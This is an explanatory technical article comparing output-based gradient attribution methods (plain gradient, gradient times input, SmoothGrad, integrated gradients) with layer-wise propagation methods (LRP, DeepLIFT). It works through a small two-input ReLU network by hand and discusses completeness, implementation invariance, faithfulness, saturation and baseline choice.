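# Gradient attribution in neural networks: propagating scores layer by layer or computing them from the output

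## Attribution, gradients and the backward pass

Attribution methods explain the output of a neural network by giving each part of its input a score. In a photograph the parts are pixels, and the output might be the network's score for the label "dog". In a sentence the parts are words or fragments of words. A positive score means the part raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. Engineers use these scores to find out whether a network relies on something it should not. US lenders who turn down a loan application must by law give the applicant their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate those reasons with attribution methods.

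Some methods compute the gradient of the network's output, which is the ordinary derivative from calculus. Others pass the output back through the network one layer at a time, splitting it up at each layer by a hand-chosen rule. A gradient takes one line of code, so it is fair to ask whether the layer-by-layer rules are needed.

### Scores and baselines

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the usual definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network F and an input x = (x1, …, xn), an attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th is the contribution of xi to F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of anything to explain, and is often an all-black picture for images or all zeros for plain numbers. They argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened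 without the supposed cause.

Most networks have many outputs, such as one per label, so the user first has to pick the output to explain. The scored parts need not be inputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features, to internal components such as single neurons, and to training examples. The first two share most of their mathematics, while attribution to training examples is a separate subject.

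### A network small enough to do by hand

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The nonlinearity makes depth worthwhile, because without it each output of a stack of layers would be just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A widely used nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

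Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2)

y = 3·h1 + h2

All biases are zero. For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden units are h1 = ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(4) = 4, and the output is y = 3·1 + 4 = 7. An attribution for this network is a pair of numbers, one for x1 and one for x2, that in some sense accounts for the output of 7.

The gradient of y is also a pair of numbers, the rates at which y changes with x1 and with x2. By the chain rule, the derivative along one route from an input to y is the product of the derivatives of its steps, and the derivative for the input is the sum of these products over all its routes. The route from x1 through h1 has weight 1, ReLU slope 1 and weight 3, which multiply to 3. The route through h2 gives 1·1·1 = 1, so the derivative for x1 is 4. For x2 the two routes give −1·1·3 = −3 and 2·1·1 =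 2, so its derivative is −1 and the gradient is (4, −1). As a check, raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 raises y from 7 to 7.04.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which is different from how much each input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of two investments, in which the final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives these contributions, and in a linear model this is all that attribution requires. Attribution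 methods disagree because of the nonlinearities in a network.

### How software computes a gradient

Adding up routes one by one is hopeless in a network of any size. With ten hidden layers of 100 units each, 10²⁰ routes lead from one input to one output. Software avoids the problem with a technique called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, or backpropagation when the function is a network's training error. It works in two phases. The forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then starts at the output with the number 1 and works down, computing for each quantity the derivative of y with respect to it from the derivatives just above. In the running example, with z1 and z2 for the sums inside the two ReLUs:

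| Quantity | Value | Derivative of y | How the backward pass obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 7 | 1 | starting value |
| h1 | 1 | 3 | 1 × weight 3 |
| h2 | 4 | 1 | 1 × weight 1 |
| z1 = x1 − x2 | 1 | 3 | 3 × ReLU slope 1 |
| z2 = x1 + 2·x2 | 4 | 1 | 1 × ReLU slope 1 |
| x1 | 2 | 4 | 3·1 + 1·1 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 | 3·(−1) + 1·2 |

One such pass returns the derivatives for all inputs, however many there are. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that this takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the function itself, always below six and typically two to three. On a 50-variable function from physics, reverse mode took about twice as long as one evaluation of the function, while changing the variables one at a time took about 29 times as long. Reverse mode needs more memory, however, because the program has to keep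 the intermediate values. *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, describes the same routine. The library records each operation as the network runs, then uses the chain rule to trace the record from the output back to the inputs.

Even the plain gradient is computed by a layer-by-layer backward pass. The methods differ in the factor that the pass applies at each layer, not in whether they use such a pass.

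For the true gradient, that factor is not a free choice, because the output function already fixes the result. The layers are only a convenient way to compute it. Near x = (2, 1) both ReLUs are active, so the whole network reduces to y = 3(x1 − x2) + (x1 + 2·x2) = 4·x1 − x2, and we can read off the gradient (4, −1) without using the layers. If someone edits the backward pass to multiply by ½ at the first ReLU, where the true slope is 1, the forward pass still gives y = 7, but the backward pass returns (2.5, 0.5), and the score for x2 changes sign. There may be a good reason to use ½, but it has to come from something other than y as a function of x1 and x2.

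The true gradient depends on a convention in one place, where the input to a ReLU is zero. ReLU has a kink there and therefore no derivative, but a program still has to return a value. PyTorch uses the smallest admissible slope, which for ReLU is zero. In the running example, this matters only on the lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −2·x2.

### Two families of methods

Output-based methods define their scores from the output function and its true derivatives, regardless of the network's layers. The simplest is gradient times input, which multiplies each input by its derivative and gives (4·2, −1·1) = (8, −1) in the running example. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from the baseline to the input, is also output-based. Software still evaluates these formulas with a backward pass through the layers, but working directly from the formula for y would give the same scores.

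Propagated methods define their scores by the backward pass itself. They assign the output a quantity called relevance, usually the output's own value. A local rule at each layer then divides each unit's relevance among the units below it, until all of it reaches the inputs. The best-known examples are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. LRP is a collection of rules, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the choice of rule for each layer as a design decision that should be justified.

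Papers disagree on whether propagation methods count as gradient methods. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) presents "attribution propagation" as an alternative to calculating gradients. Ancona and colleagues count LRP and DeepLIFT as gradient-based because they proved that one common LRP rule and one version of DeepLIFT are equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinearity's slope replaced by a different factor, like the ½ above. This altered pass produces a modified gradient. Recent work on language models uses the same approach. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes relevance patching, which changes the backpropagation rules and then computes gradient times input as usual. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) runs LRP through standard differentiation software, with the modified backward pass as the only relevance code.

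Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, distinguish the two approaches by purpose. They say relevance propagation shows how the inputs share the output between them, while gradient-based attribution shows how the output would respond to a small change. This distinction fits the bare gradient, but it fits gradient times input less well. They class gradient times input as gradient-based, yet its scores of 8 and −1 also add up to the output of 7.

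### Three senses of "needed"

Layer-by-layer propagation could be needed for three purposes. It is needed to compute the scores if no call to the ordinary gradient routine returns the same numbers, so a program has to run a dedicated relevance recursion. It is needed to define the scores if they depend on the rules chosen for the layers and the output function alone does not determine them. It is needed to analyze a method if understanding how it behaves on a whole network requires studying what it does at each layer.

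How a method is implemented, how it is defined and how it is easiest to understand are separate questions. LRP doesn't need a separate procedure when a programmer runs it through standard software with a modified backward pass, but its definition still depends on a rule at every layer. And a method defined without reference to layers might still be easiest to understand one layer at a time.

### Completeness, implementation invariance and faithfulness

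Arguments about which scores are better usually appeal to one of three standards.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. With the baseline (0, 0), where the example network returns 0, the scores must sum to 7. Gradient times input meets this requirement, but the raw gradient doesn't, because it sums to 3. With the baseline (2, 0), where the network returns 8, the scores must sum to −1. Propagated methods often impose a stricter version called conservation, which keeps the total the same at every layer. In the example network, the hidden units could carry relevance 3 and 4, the amounts they add to y. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that conservation at every layer implies completeness at the input. Completeness is a weak test by itself, because with the baseline (0,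 0) both (7, 0) and (100, −93) pass it.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. If the example's first hidden unit were ReLU(3·x1 − 3·x2), with an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 3, the weights would differ, but y and its gradient would be the same for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the requirement, argue that credit for an output does not depend on implementation details, and that training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance. True gradients meet the requirement, but LRP and DeepLIFT do not. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two equivalent networks that the methods score differently.

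How much that counts against a propagated method depends on what the scores are for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, without judging whether the assumption is right. It is easy to doubt, because two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and return identical results. Someone who wants to know how this particular network arrived at 7 may want scores that depend on its internal structure. For scores on hidden units, the requirement hardly makes sense, since an equivalent network may not have those units.

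Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually remove or change the scored parts and compare the effect on the output with the scores. In the running example, setting x1 to zero lowers y from 7 to 2, a drop of 5, but gradient times input gave x1 a score of 8. Setting x2 to zero raises y by 1, to 8, which matches its score of −1.

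No other pair of scores would match the effect of every deletion either. To match the effect of deleting each input alone, the scores must be (5, −1), which sum to 4, but deleting both inputs lowers y by 7. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can match the effect of every possible deletion unless the network behaves linearly. This is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

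Tests of faithfulness can disagree. One common test measures how well the scores predict the effect of random changes to the input. Another keeps only the top-scored parts of the input and checks whether the output is preserved, and a third deletes those parts and checks whether the output falls. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a claim that one method is more faithful than another means little unless the test is specified.

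Deletion can also produce inputs unlike any used in training. If all the training photographs were whole, blanking out the dog's head creates such an input, and the output may fall because the picture is strange, regardless of what the head contributed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and the interventions to be of a kind used in training.

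## Computing attributions from the model's output

The best-known output-based methods are the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. All four use the true derivative ∂F/∂xi of the network's output. They differ in where they evaluate it and what they multiply it by.

| Method | Score for input i | What it measures | Backward passes | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
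| Plain gradient | ∂F/∂xi at x | Change in output per unit change in xi | 1 | (4, −1) |
| Gradient times input | xi · ∂F/∂xi at x | Contribution of xi, if F were linear with these slopes | 1 | (8, −1) |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∂F/∂xi over n noisy copies of x | Average slope around x | n, often 50 | (3.24, −0.35), with noise of standard deviation 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (xi − xi′) · average of ∂F/∂xi on the line from x′ to x | Share of the change from F(x′) to F(x) | 20 to 300 | (8, −1), with baseline (0, 0) |

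The plain gradient is the oldest of the four in image work. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, in which the brightest pixels have the derivatives of largest magnitude. A color pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the map shows only the largest of their absolute values (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024). The map therefore doesn't show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

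SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. In the running example, very small noise almost always leaves both ReLUs active, so the average stays at (4, −1). Noise with standard deviation 1 switches off the first ReLU in about 24% of samples and the second in about 4%, which gives the scores in the table. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of F. SmoothGrad is therefore output-based, but it differentiates the blurred F instead of F itself. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients, and the result is then no longer the gradient of the blurred F.

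Integrated gradients has the formula

IGi = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line, at one backward pass each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

### Why gradient times input sums to 7

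The two scores 8 and −1 add up to the network's output because of a theorem of Euler's about functions that scale. Suppose that multiplying the whole input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t to the power k:

F(tx) = tᵏ · F(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to t. On the left, every input changes at once, so the chain rule gives the sum of xi · ∂F/∂xi, evaluated at tx. On the right, the derivative is k · tᵏ⁻¹ · F(x). Setting t = 1 gives

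x1 · ∂F/∂x1 + … + xn · ∂F/∂xn = k · F(x)

so gradient times input sums to k times the output. For F = x1 · x2, doubling both inputs quadruples the output and k is 2. At (3, 2) the output is 6, the gradient is (2, 3), and the scores (6, 6) sum to 12.

A ReLU network without biases has k = 1. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum in the first layer, and ReLU(2z) = 2 · ReLU(z), so the doubling carries through each layer to the output. The running example gives 7 at (2, 1) and 14 at (4, 2). At its kink, a ReLU has input 0 and output 0, so its output still equals its input times the slope, whatever slope the software uses.

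Gradient times input is complete for some nonlinear functions too, although Sarpong and Commey list it as complete only for linear ones. The example network is nonlinear, since it bends along two lines, but its scores always sum to its output.

Gradient times input no longer sums to the output when the network has biases. If the first hidden unit has a bias of −0.5, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), the output at (2, 1) falls to 3 · 0.5 + 4 = 5.5, but the gradient is still (4, −1), and gradient times input still sums to 7. The sum also doesn't match the output in transformers, the networks behind most language models, because some of their operations don't scale in proportion to their inputs.

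### Why integrated gradients always adds up

Integrated gradients is complete with or without biases. To prove it, write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at a point on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xi − xi′) · ∂F/∂xi

with the derivatives evaluated at that point. Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the scores. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so isolated kinks on the line don't affect the integral.

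The network with the −0.5 bias outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The first ReLU is off for the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and on for the second half. The derivative for x1 is therefore 1 and then 4, averaging 2.5, and the derivative for x2 is 2 and then −1, averaging 0.5. The scores are (5, 0.5), which sum to the network's output of 5.5. Gradient times input gave x2 a score of −1, so x2 lowers the output according to that method but raises it according to this one.

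Without the bias, integrated gradients and gradient times input agree exactly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved a general version in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If multiplying the input by α multiplies F by αᵏ, then the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. With a zero baseline, the integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. When k = 1, the gradient is the same at every point between zero and the input, so its average is the gradient at the input.

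### Networks that need only one pass

Hesse and colleagues used this result to design networks. They trained three well-known image classifiers on the ImageNet collection of photographs, each with and without biases, and compared the two versions' top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's first five guesses.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
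| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Gap between gradient times input and integrated gradients, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| The same gap, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The small gaps in the last row come from approximating the integral with a finite number of points. The gaps in ordinary networks are very large, so gradient times input is not a suitable faster substitute for integrated gradients there.

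The reduction in computation matters most when attributions are part of training, for example to penalize a network for relying on the wrong features, because every training step then needs new scores. Hesse and colleagues compared their one-pass method with expected gradients, a method related to integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Training a ResNet-50 took about 130 times as long using expected gradients with 32 baseline samples as it did using the one-pass method.

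Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits. A network without biases must return zero for a zero input, all its layers must scale in the required way, and the baseline has to be zero. The approach also can't explain an existing network that has biases. But where it applies, a single call to the ordinary gradient routine gives complete scores, and the user doesn't have to choose a rule for any layer.

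### Why the inner workings don't matter

All four methods are implementation invariant. A derivative is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in input, so two networks that return the same output for every input have the same derivatives, and any score computed from those derivatives is also the same. Sundararajan and colleagues relate this property to the chain rule. If h is an intermediate quantity between g and f, then ∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g, so h drops out of the product.

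Software can break the guarantee at a kink, where the computed gradient can depend on how the function is written. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but a program that uses slope 0 for ReLU at 0 returns a derivative of 0 at x = 0. This error affects the computed value at isolated points, not the definition.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it goes flat, which leaves an input that mattered a great deal with a derivative near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both assign x an attribution of zero, even though x alone produced the output. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to sample points below x = 1, where F still rises. LRP and DeepLIFT deal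 with the problem by measuring change over larger steps instead of using the slope at a point.

Integrated gradients also solves this example, without layer rules. The derivative is 1 on half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1. Sarpong and Commey accept integration as the remedy for saturation but warn that the result still depends on the baseline and the path.

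Saturation can still affect integrated gradients. For example, a small network without biases can compute the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2, even though setting x2 to zero would reduce the output to 0. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

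### Shattered gradients

Gradient maps of images often look like static. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "shattered gradients" in a study of why very deep networks are hard to train. The researchers computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values in networks with a single input and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input value to the next, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighboring values are unrelated.

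They also proved that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, falling to about 0.001 after ten. In residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the depth if the network also normalizes and rescales its layers.

This analysis is weaker evidence against gradient attribution than it looks, because it covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. Smilkov and colleagues offer better evidence from a trained image classifier. They changed an image gradually in one direction, by so little that the first and last versions looked identical, and the classifier labeled every version correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply.

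Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise reflects something real about the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-based Explanations*, argue that it does. They trained networks that were identical except for the sharpness of the kink in their ReLUs, with ten random starts for each of four image datasets. Sharper kinks consistently gave noisier gradients. They conclude that the noise reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail in the image, and that a smoothed gradient explains a smoother function than the one the network computes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues make it hard to call the gradient wrong, but a correct gradient may still be of little use if it holds only for changes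 to the image that are too small to see.

Later papers describe several problems with SmoothGrad. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, which adds new noise to the map. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports criticism that the explanations can change drastically with the noise level. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many backward passes. The same paper notes that researchers have also applied this kind of smoothing to LRP, which suggests that layer rules don't remove all of the noise.

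Integrated gradients averages out some of the noise, but Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, find that much of it remains. On a typical line from a black image to a photograph, the output is flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off. The flat stretches contribute noisy spikes in the gradient. Their method splits each step's change in output among the pixels according to the squared gradients, and keeps the split nearly even unless some gradients are large.

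The comparison covered six methods on six image networks. One test restores pixels in order of their scores and tracks the network's confidence. SmoothGrad came last in this test on every network, scoring 0.18 on ResNet101 against 0.40 for integrated gradients. The new method used only true gradients, with no special rule at any layer. Averaged over the experiments, its scores were about 47 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method. Its average lead on faithfulness tests such as pixel restoration was only 0.44%, so a large reduction in noise barely improved the ranking of the pixels.

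### Tiny linear regions

Another way to score inputs is the first-order Taylor expansion. It takes a reference point near x, usually one where the output is zero, and multiplies each input's difference from that point by the output's derivative with respect to that input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and changes at the border. The expansion is therefore sure to be exact only if x and the reference point are in the same region.

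*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists the reasons that the inventors of this layer-by-layer method gave for not expanding the whole output at once. An imperceptible change to the input can change the output a lot, so the distance to the reference point may mean nothing to a person. The reference point may also be hard to find, and the gradients are shattered. Sixt and Landgraf think the more general problem is that the network's linear regions are tiny, since their number grows exponentially with depth in the worst case, and this leaves very little room for a valid reference point.

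This objection is serious for a single Taylor expansion of the output but much weaker for integrated gradients. The completeness proof above holds however many borders the line crosses, although more borders may require more backward passes. Without biases, the line from zero to the input crosses no borders. In the running example, the borders x1 = x2 and x1 = −2·x2 cut the plane into four wedges that meet at zero, and the line from zero to any input stays within one wedge. More layers can make the wedges narrower, but each wedge still extends outward from zero indefinitely.

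### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients requires a baseline, and the scores depend on which one is chosen. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) in the running example changes the scores from (8, −1) to (5, 0). The second input now equals its baseline value, so its score must be zero. Likewise, with a black baseline, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score zero, even if the ball is what the classifier recognized. Smilkov and colleagues observe this problem in any method that multiplies by pixel values.

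The choice of baseline has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a faithfulness measure where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average-color one and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The scores of a variant that takes a different route from baseline to input varied much less, between 0.314 and 0.345. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also describes the baseline as the most notable practical limitation of integrated gradients.

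The path between the two points is also a choice. The completeness proof works for any path, but the individual scores depend on which one is used. In the running example, starting from (0, 0) and raising x2 to 1 before raising x1 to 2 gives scores of (5, 2). Raising x1 first gives (8, −1), and averaging over the two orders gives (6.5, 0.5). All three results are complete and implementation invariant, but x2's score is positive in two of them and negative in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines. Averaging over all orders also has this property.

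Sarpong and Commey don't regard baseline dependence as a defect, as long as people state which baseline they used. Changing the baseline changes the question, for example from "why 7 rather than 0?" to "why 7 rather than 2?" They also count LRP and DeepLIFT as methods that depend on a reference, so propagating scores layer by layer doesn't avoid the choice of baseline.

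## Passing relevance backward with a rule at each layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels count for a classifier's decision and which count against it. LRP divides up the classifier's output. They chose this over the plain gradient because the gradient has no direct relation to the size of the output.

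### LRP step by step

1. Run the network forward and store the value of every unit.
2. Set the relevance of the output unit to its own value.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, using a local rule.
4. Add up what each lower unit receives. This sum is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the relevance reaches the inputs.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes removing it first, so that LRP starts from the score.

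The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. If a lower unit i has the value ai, and its weight to unit j is wij, then it contributes zij = ai · wij to unit j. Write zj for the sum of these contributions plus the bias. Unit j then passes to unit i the amount

Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj

where Rj is the relevance of unit j. The z+ rule has the same form but counts only the positive contributions, both in the numerator and in the sum. In the running example, the two rules give:

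| Unit | Relevance | Contributions it receives | Passed down by the basic rule | Passed down by the z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 7 | 3 from h1, 4 from h2 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| h1 | 3 | 2 from x1, −1 from x2 | 6 and −3 | 3 and 0 |
| h2 | 4 | 2 from x1, 2 from x2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Total for (x1, x2) | | | (8, −1) | (5, 2) |

The basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, as it always does in a ReLU network without biases. Both rules keep the total at 7 in every layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

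The two rules disagree about whether x2 raised or lowered the output. x2 reduces h1, which lowers the output by 3, and increases h2, which raises the output by 2. The basic rule counts both effects, while the z+ rule ignores the decrease and gives x1 correspondingly less credit. The effect of removing x2 matches the basic rule's score of −1 for x2, but the effect of removing x1 matches the z+ rule's score of 5 for x1, so deleting inputs doesn't show which rule is right.

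Biases break conservation under the basic rule by making the total relevance differ between layers, just as they stop gradient times input from summing to the output. Bach and colleagues describe the difference as relevance that the bias absorbs or injects, and suggest spreading it over the lower units if necessary.

### The other LRP rules

| Rule | Fraction of unit j's relevance passed to unit i | Purpose | Scores in the running example |
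|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zij / zj | Follow each contribution to the sum | (8, −1) |
| ε | zij / (zj + ε), or zij / (zj − ε) if zj is negative | Avoid dividing by a number near zero | (4.6, 0.1), with ε = 1 below the hidden units |
| γ | As in the basic rule, after multiplying positive weights by 1 + γ | Favor positive contributions without ignoring negative ones | (6, 1), with γ = 1 |
| αβ | α · (share of the positive contributions) + β · (share of the negative contributions), with α + β = 1 | Control positive and negative evidence separately | (6.5, 0.5), with α = 1.5 and β = −0.5 |
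| z+ | Share of the positive contributions only | Keep every score at zero or above | (5, 2) |

The ε rule addresses the basic rule's tendency to multiply relevance by large factors when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If x2 were 1.99, h1 would receive 2 and −1.99, which sum to 0.01. The basic rule would then pass down 200 and −199 times the relevance of h1. In this network, the relevance of h1 would shrink to 0.03, so the inputs would receive only 6 and −5.97. But if a different rule in the layer above set the relevance of h1, it might not shrink enough to offset the large factors.

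Adding ε to the denominator limits the fractions, but relevance is no longer exactly conserved. With ε = 1, h1 passes on only half of its relevance and h2 four-fifths, so the scores sum to 4.7 instead of 7. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε would absorb all the relevance.

The γ rule is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. In the running example, the score for x2 is 2 − 3/(1 + 2γ), which is negative when γ is below 0.25 and positive when it is above. The user's choice of γ therefore determines the sign of the score, even though γ has no effect on the network's output.

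Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ rule to stabilize the scores without losing relevance to ε. β must be negative for opposing inputs to receive negative scores, because a negative contribution divided by a negative sum gives a positive fraction. The rule also needs a special case for units such as h2 that receive no negative contributions, since their β fraction would be zero divided by zero. For these units, the scores in the table use only the positive share. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule when the lower units are never negative.

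Practitioners often combine rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the γ rule for the lower convolutional layers and the ε or basic rule for other layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε rule with ε = 1 in the final, fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below it.

Conservation alone does not determine which rule to use. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and say that different algorithms can satisfy them. Dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give (4, 3) in the running example, which also sums to 7. They reject a rule of this kind for a linear classifier because every input would get a score with the same sign as the output. Their reason is sensible, but it comes from an idea of what a score should mean rather than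 from conservation.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT to explain the difference between a network's output and its output on a baseline input. The user chooses the baseline input and runs the network on it to get a baseline value for every unit. The symbol Δ denotes the difference between a unit's actual value and its baseline value. DeepLIFT requires the contributions to the output's difference, Δy, to sum to Δy, a property also called completeness.

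For each connection, DeepLIFT computes a multiplier, which is the contribution divided by the change in the lower unit. Multipliers follow a chain rule like that for derivatives, so one backward pass is enough. For a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinearity, the Rescale rule uses

multiplier = Δh / Δz

where z is the number going into the nonlinearity and h the number coming out. The true derivative is the slope at one point, while this is the average slope between the baseline and the input.

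Take the running example with the bias of −0.5 on h1 and the baseline (0, 0). The sum inside the first ReLU rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and its output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.5. The second ReLU has a multiplier of 1. The scores are

x1: 2 · (1 · 0.5 · 3 + 1 · 1 · 1) = 5

x2: 1 · (−1 · 0.5 · 3 + 2 · 1 · 1) = 0.5

Integrated gradients gave the same scores by averaging gradients along a line. The two methods agree in any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because the average slope of each ReLU along the line is Δh / Δz. They can differ in deeper networks.

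Rescale handles saturation. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is zero but Rescale gives x the full score of 1. Rescale also avoids a sudden jump in the score at a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of zero just below x = 10 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, while Rescale gives 0.01 at x = 10.01, which equals the output.

But Rescale handles canceling inputs poorly. In the network that computes min(x1, x2), it gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It adds up the positive and negative changes going into a nonlinearity separately, then averages the effect of each total over the two orders in which the totals could be added.

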